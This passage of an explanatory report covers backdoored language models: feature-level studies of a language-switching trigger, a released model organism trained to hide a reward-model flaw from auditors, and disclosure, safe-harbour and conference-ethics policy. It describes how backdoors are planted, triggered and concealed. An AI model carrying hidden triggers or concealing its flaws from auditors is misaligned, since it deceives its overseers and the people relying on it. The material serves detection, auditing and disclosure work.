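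Antoun and colleagues used the models to separate two kinds of internal feature that a scanner might look for. Some features reliably indicated that the trigger was present, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Others controlled the change. In the best runs on the 8B model, switching off a selected group of these controlling features cut the rate of French answers by 79 percentage points, and activating a feature made up to 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same split between features that detect the trigger and features that control the behavior, even if those features are elsewhere in the model. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse a model's existing parts.

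A declared trigger doesn't always work. The training data of Apertus, another open model family, included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, that were meant to make the model answer in German after a trigger. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not activate this backdoor reliably, and they suspect that there were too few examples. Developers who release such a model should therefore publish the attack success rate as well as the trigger, because otherwise testers might fault a scanner for missing a backdoor that the model never learned.

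### Sharing model organisms

Other researchers can check a detection method only if they have suitable models to test it on. Anthropic has not released the weights of the model in its auditing game, but in December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues released a replication of that model together with its training data. They argued that auditing research would benefit from more public model organisms, and that this one was useful because it had learned to hide a realistic flaw. They especially wanted people to try white-box methods on it.

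The replication also needed simpler software. Anthropic had used reinforcement learning, which requires complex software with little open-source support. Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, which more research groups can do.

The flaw is fairly harmless, since the model does things like adding film recommendations to its answers. The training that taught it to conceal the flaw is more sensitive, because another developer could adapt that method to a model with a more harmful flaw. However, defenders need models that conceal their flaws in order to test audits properly.

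The released data could also spread the flaw by accident. If a developer's crawler collected the documents about errors in reward models, a future model might learn the same false claims. Researchers can reduce this risk by putting the documents in a password-protected archive and adding a unique string that lets developers filter them out. Public release also makes a blind audit harder, since auditors can look up the answer.

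With gated access, researchers ask the owner for permission to download a model and agree to conditions. The owner knows who received a copy but can't control what they do with it. The owner has much more control if the model stays on their server and others run white-box analyses there, but then the owner has to pay for the computing and can see what the outsiders are testing. Neither arrangement seems worth the trouble for a harmless payload.

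Owners can also release a model while withholding the trigger or the poisoned data. This keeps the model useful for blind tests, in which outsiders submit their guesses to someone who holds the answer. But outsiders can't check the owner's claims about the training or test methods that screen the data. A dangerous payload is a good reason to withhold the data or the whole model. If the payload is harmless, the owner could publish everything once the blind tests are finished.

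### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a real backdoor has to decide whom to tell and when. In coordinated disclosure, they tell those who can fix the flaw before telling the public. The usual steps come from software security, and several work badly for a model that people have already downloaded.

| Step | Flaw in a program | Backdoor in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Reproduce it on the current version | Measure the attack success rate and false trigger rate, and record the file's hash |
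| Report it privately | Contact the maker's security team | Choose between the base model's developer, the company that fine-tuned it, the supplier of its data and the download site |
| Agree on a publication date | Often 90 days later | Hard to set, since retraining may take much longer than writing a patch |
| Fix it | The maker writes a patch | The developer retrains from a clean checkpoint or withdraws the model |
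| Distribute the fix | Automatic updates replace many old copies | Each user has to replace their own copy |
| Publish the details | Users can check whether they have the patch | Anyone can use the trigger against the remaining copies |

If nobody knows where the backdoor came from, the person who found it might first approach the download site, which can stop new downloads without deciding who is to blame. An independent coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, can then contact several companies at once. A coordinator also helps if one of those companies may have planted the backdoor and could destroy the evidence.

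Most users don't need the trigger, because the safest response is to replace the model. The first public notice could therefore name the model, describe the damage it can do and list the hashes of the affected files. A bank, for example, could check its files against the hashes in seconds. Fine-tuned versions wouldn't match, so the download site would also have to warn people who had built on the affected model. Their testers might need the trigger, which they could receive privately.

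If the trigger is never published, outsiders can't verify the accusation against the developer, and owners of copies made without the site's knowledge may never learn how to test them. The case for publishing becomes stronger once most known users have replaced the model.

Coordinated disclosure works better when the weakness is in a dataset with known maintainers. Carlini and colleagues discovered that expired web addresses could be used to alter image datasets. They notified the maintainers and recommended defences that came close to a patch, such as adding a hash for each image. There is no similar fix for the weakness that lets a few hundred documents plant a simple backdoor, and the researchers who found it would have to warn every developer.

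### Legal protection and flaw reports

Researchers who test a proprietary model need an account with its developer. A search for triggers can involve many thousands of odd prompts, which may look like an attack and lead the developer to close the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour). Independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, so that the developer couldn't choose only friendly ones.

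A developer can waive only its own claims, so these promises would not have allowed Wu and Lu to experiment on maintainers or Mithril to break Hugging Face's rules. They also do little for someone who downloads an open-weight model, because that person needs no account.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of AI flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system would help when a backdoor reaches many products through one base model. A useful report on a backdoor would give the file's hash, the trigger, the payload, both rates and the number of tries per prompt, so that the recipient could repeat the test.

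By late 2026 developers had adopted parts of these proposals. The companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promised not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. They may hold back an evaluator's findings for at most 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase a systemic risk. A developer could well invoke that exception for a working trigger. The promise covers only evaluators who have been given access by the company, so it is much narrower than protection for anyone acting in good faith. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but each customer decides whether to adopt it.

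Since 2022, US prosecutors have been under instructions not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it is unclear how far it covers tests for AI flaws that aren't security problems.

### What conferences require

Academic conferences can refuse to publish unethical research. After the Linux case, IEEE S&P announced an ethics committee for its 2022 conference that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit. Authors would have to declare research on human subjects, and any reviewer could refer a paper to the committee. Approval from an institutional review board would not exempt a paper, because these boards don't exist everywhere and may know little about issues such as disclosing security flaws.

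USENIX Security, another major security conference, now requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work in every paper. The main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, also have rules. At NeurIPS, authors complete a checklist that covers, among other things, safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and reviewers can refer papers to ethics specialists. ICML requires an impact statement but provides a stock sentence for authors who see no consequences worth highlighting. In a paper that introduces a new backdoor, that sentence would be a poor substitute for explaining how the researchers contained the model and whom they warned.

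These checks come after the experiment. The IEEE committee could have kept the Linux paper out of its proceedings, but the maintainers had already spent their time on the patches. A team could avoid this by having its plan reviewed before it trains a model or contacts anyone, which is when the IEEE committee now says an IRB should decide. The rules also apply only to work submitted to a conference. Mithril announced PoisonGPT on its own blog, so it needed no committee's approval.
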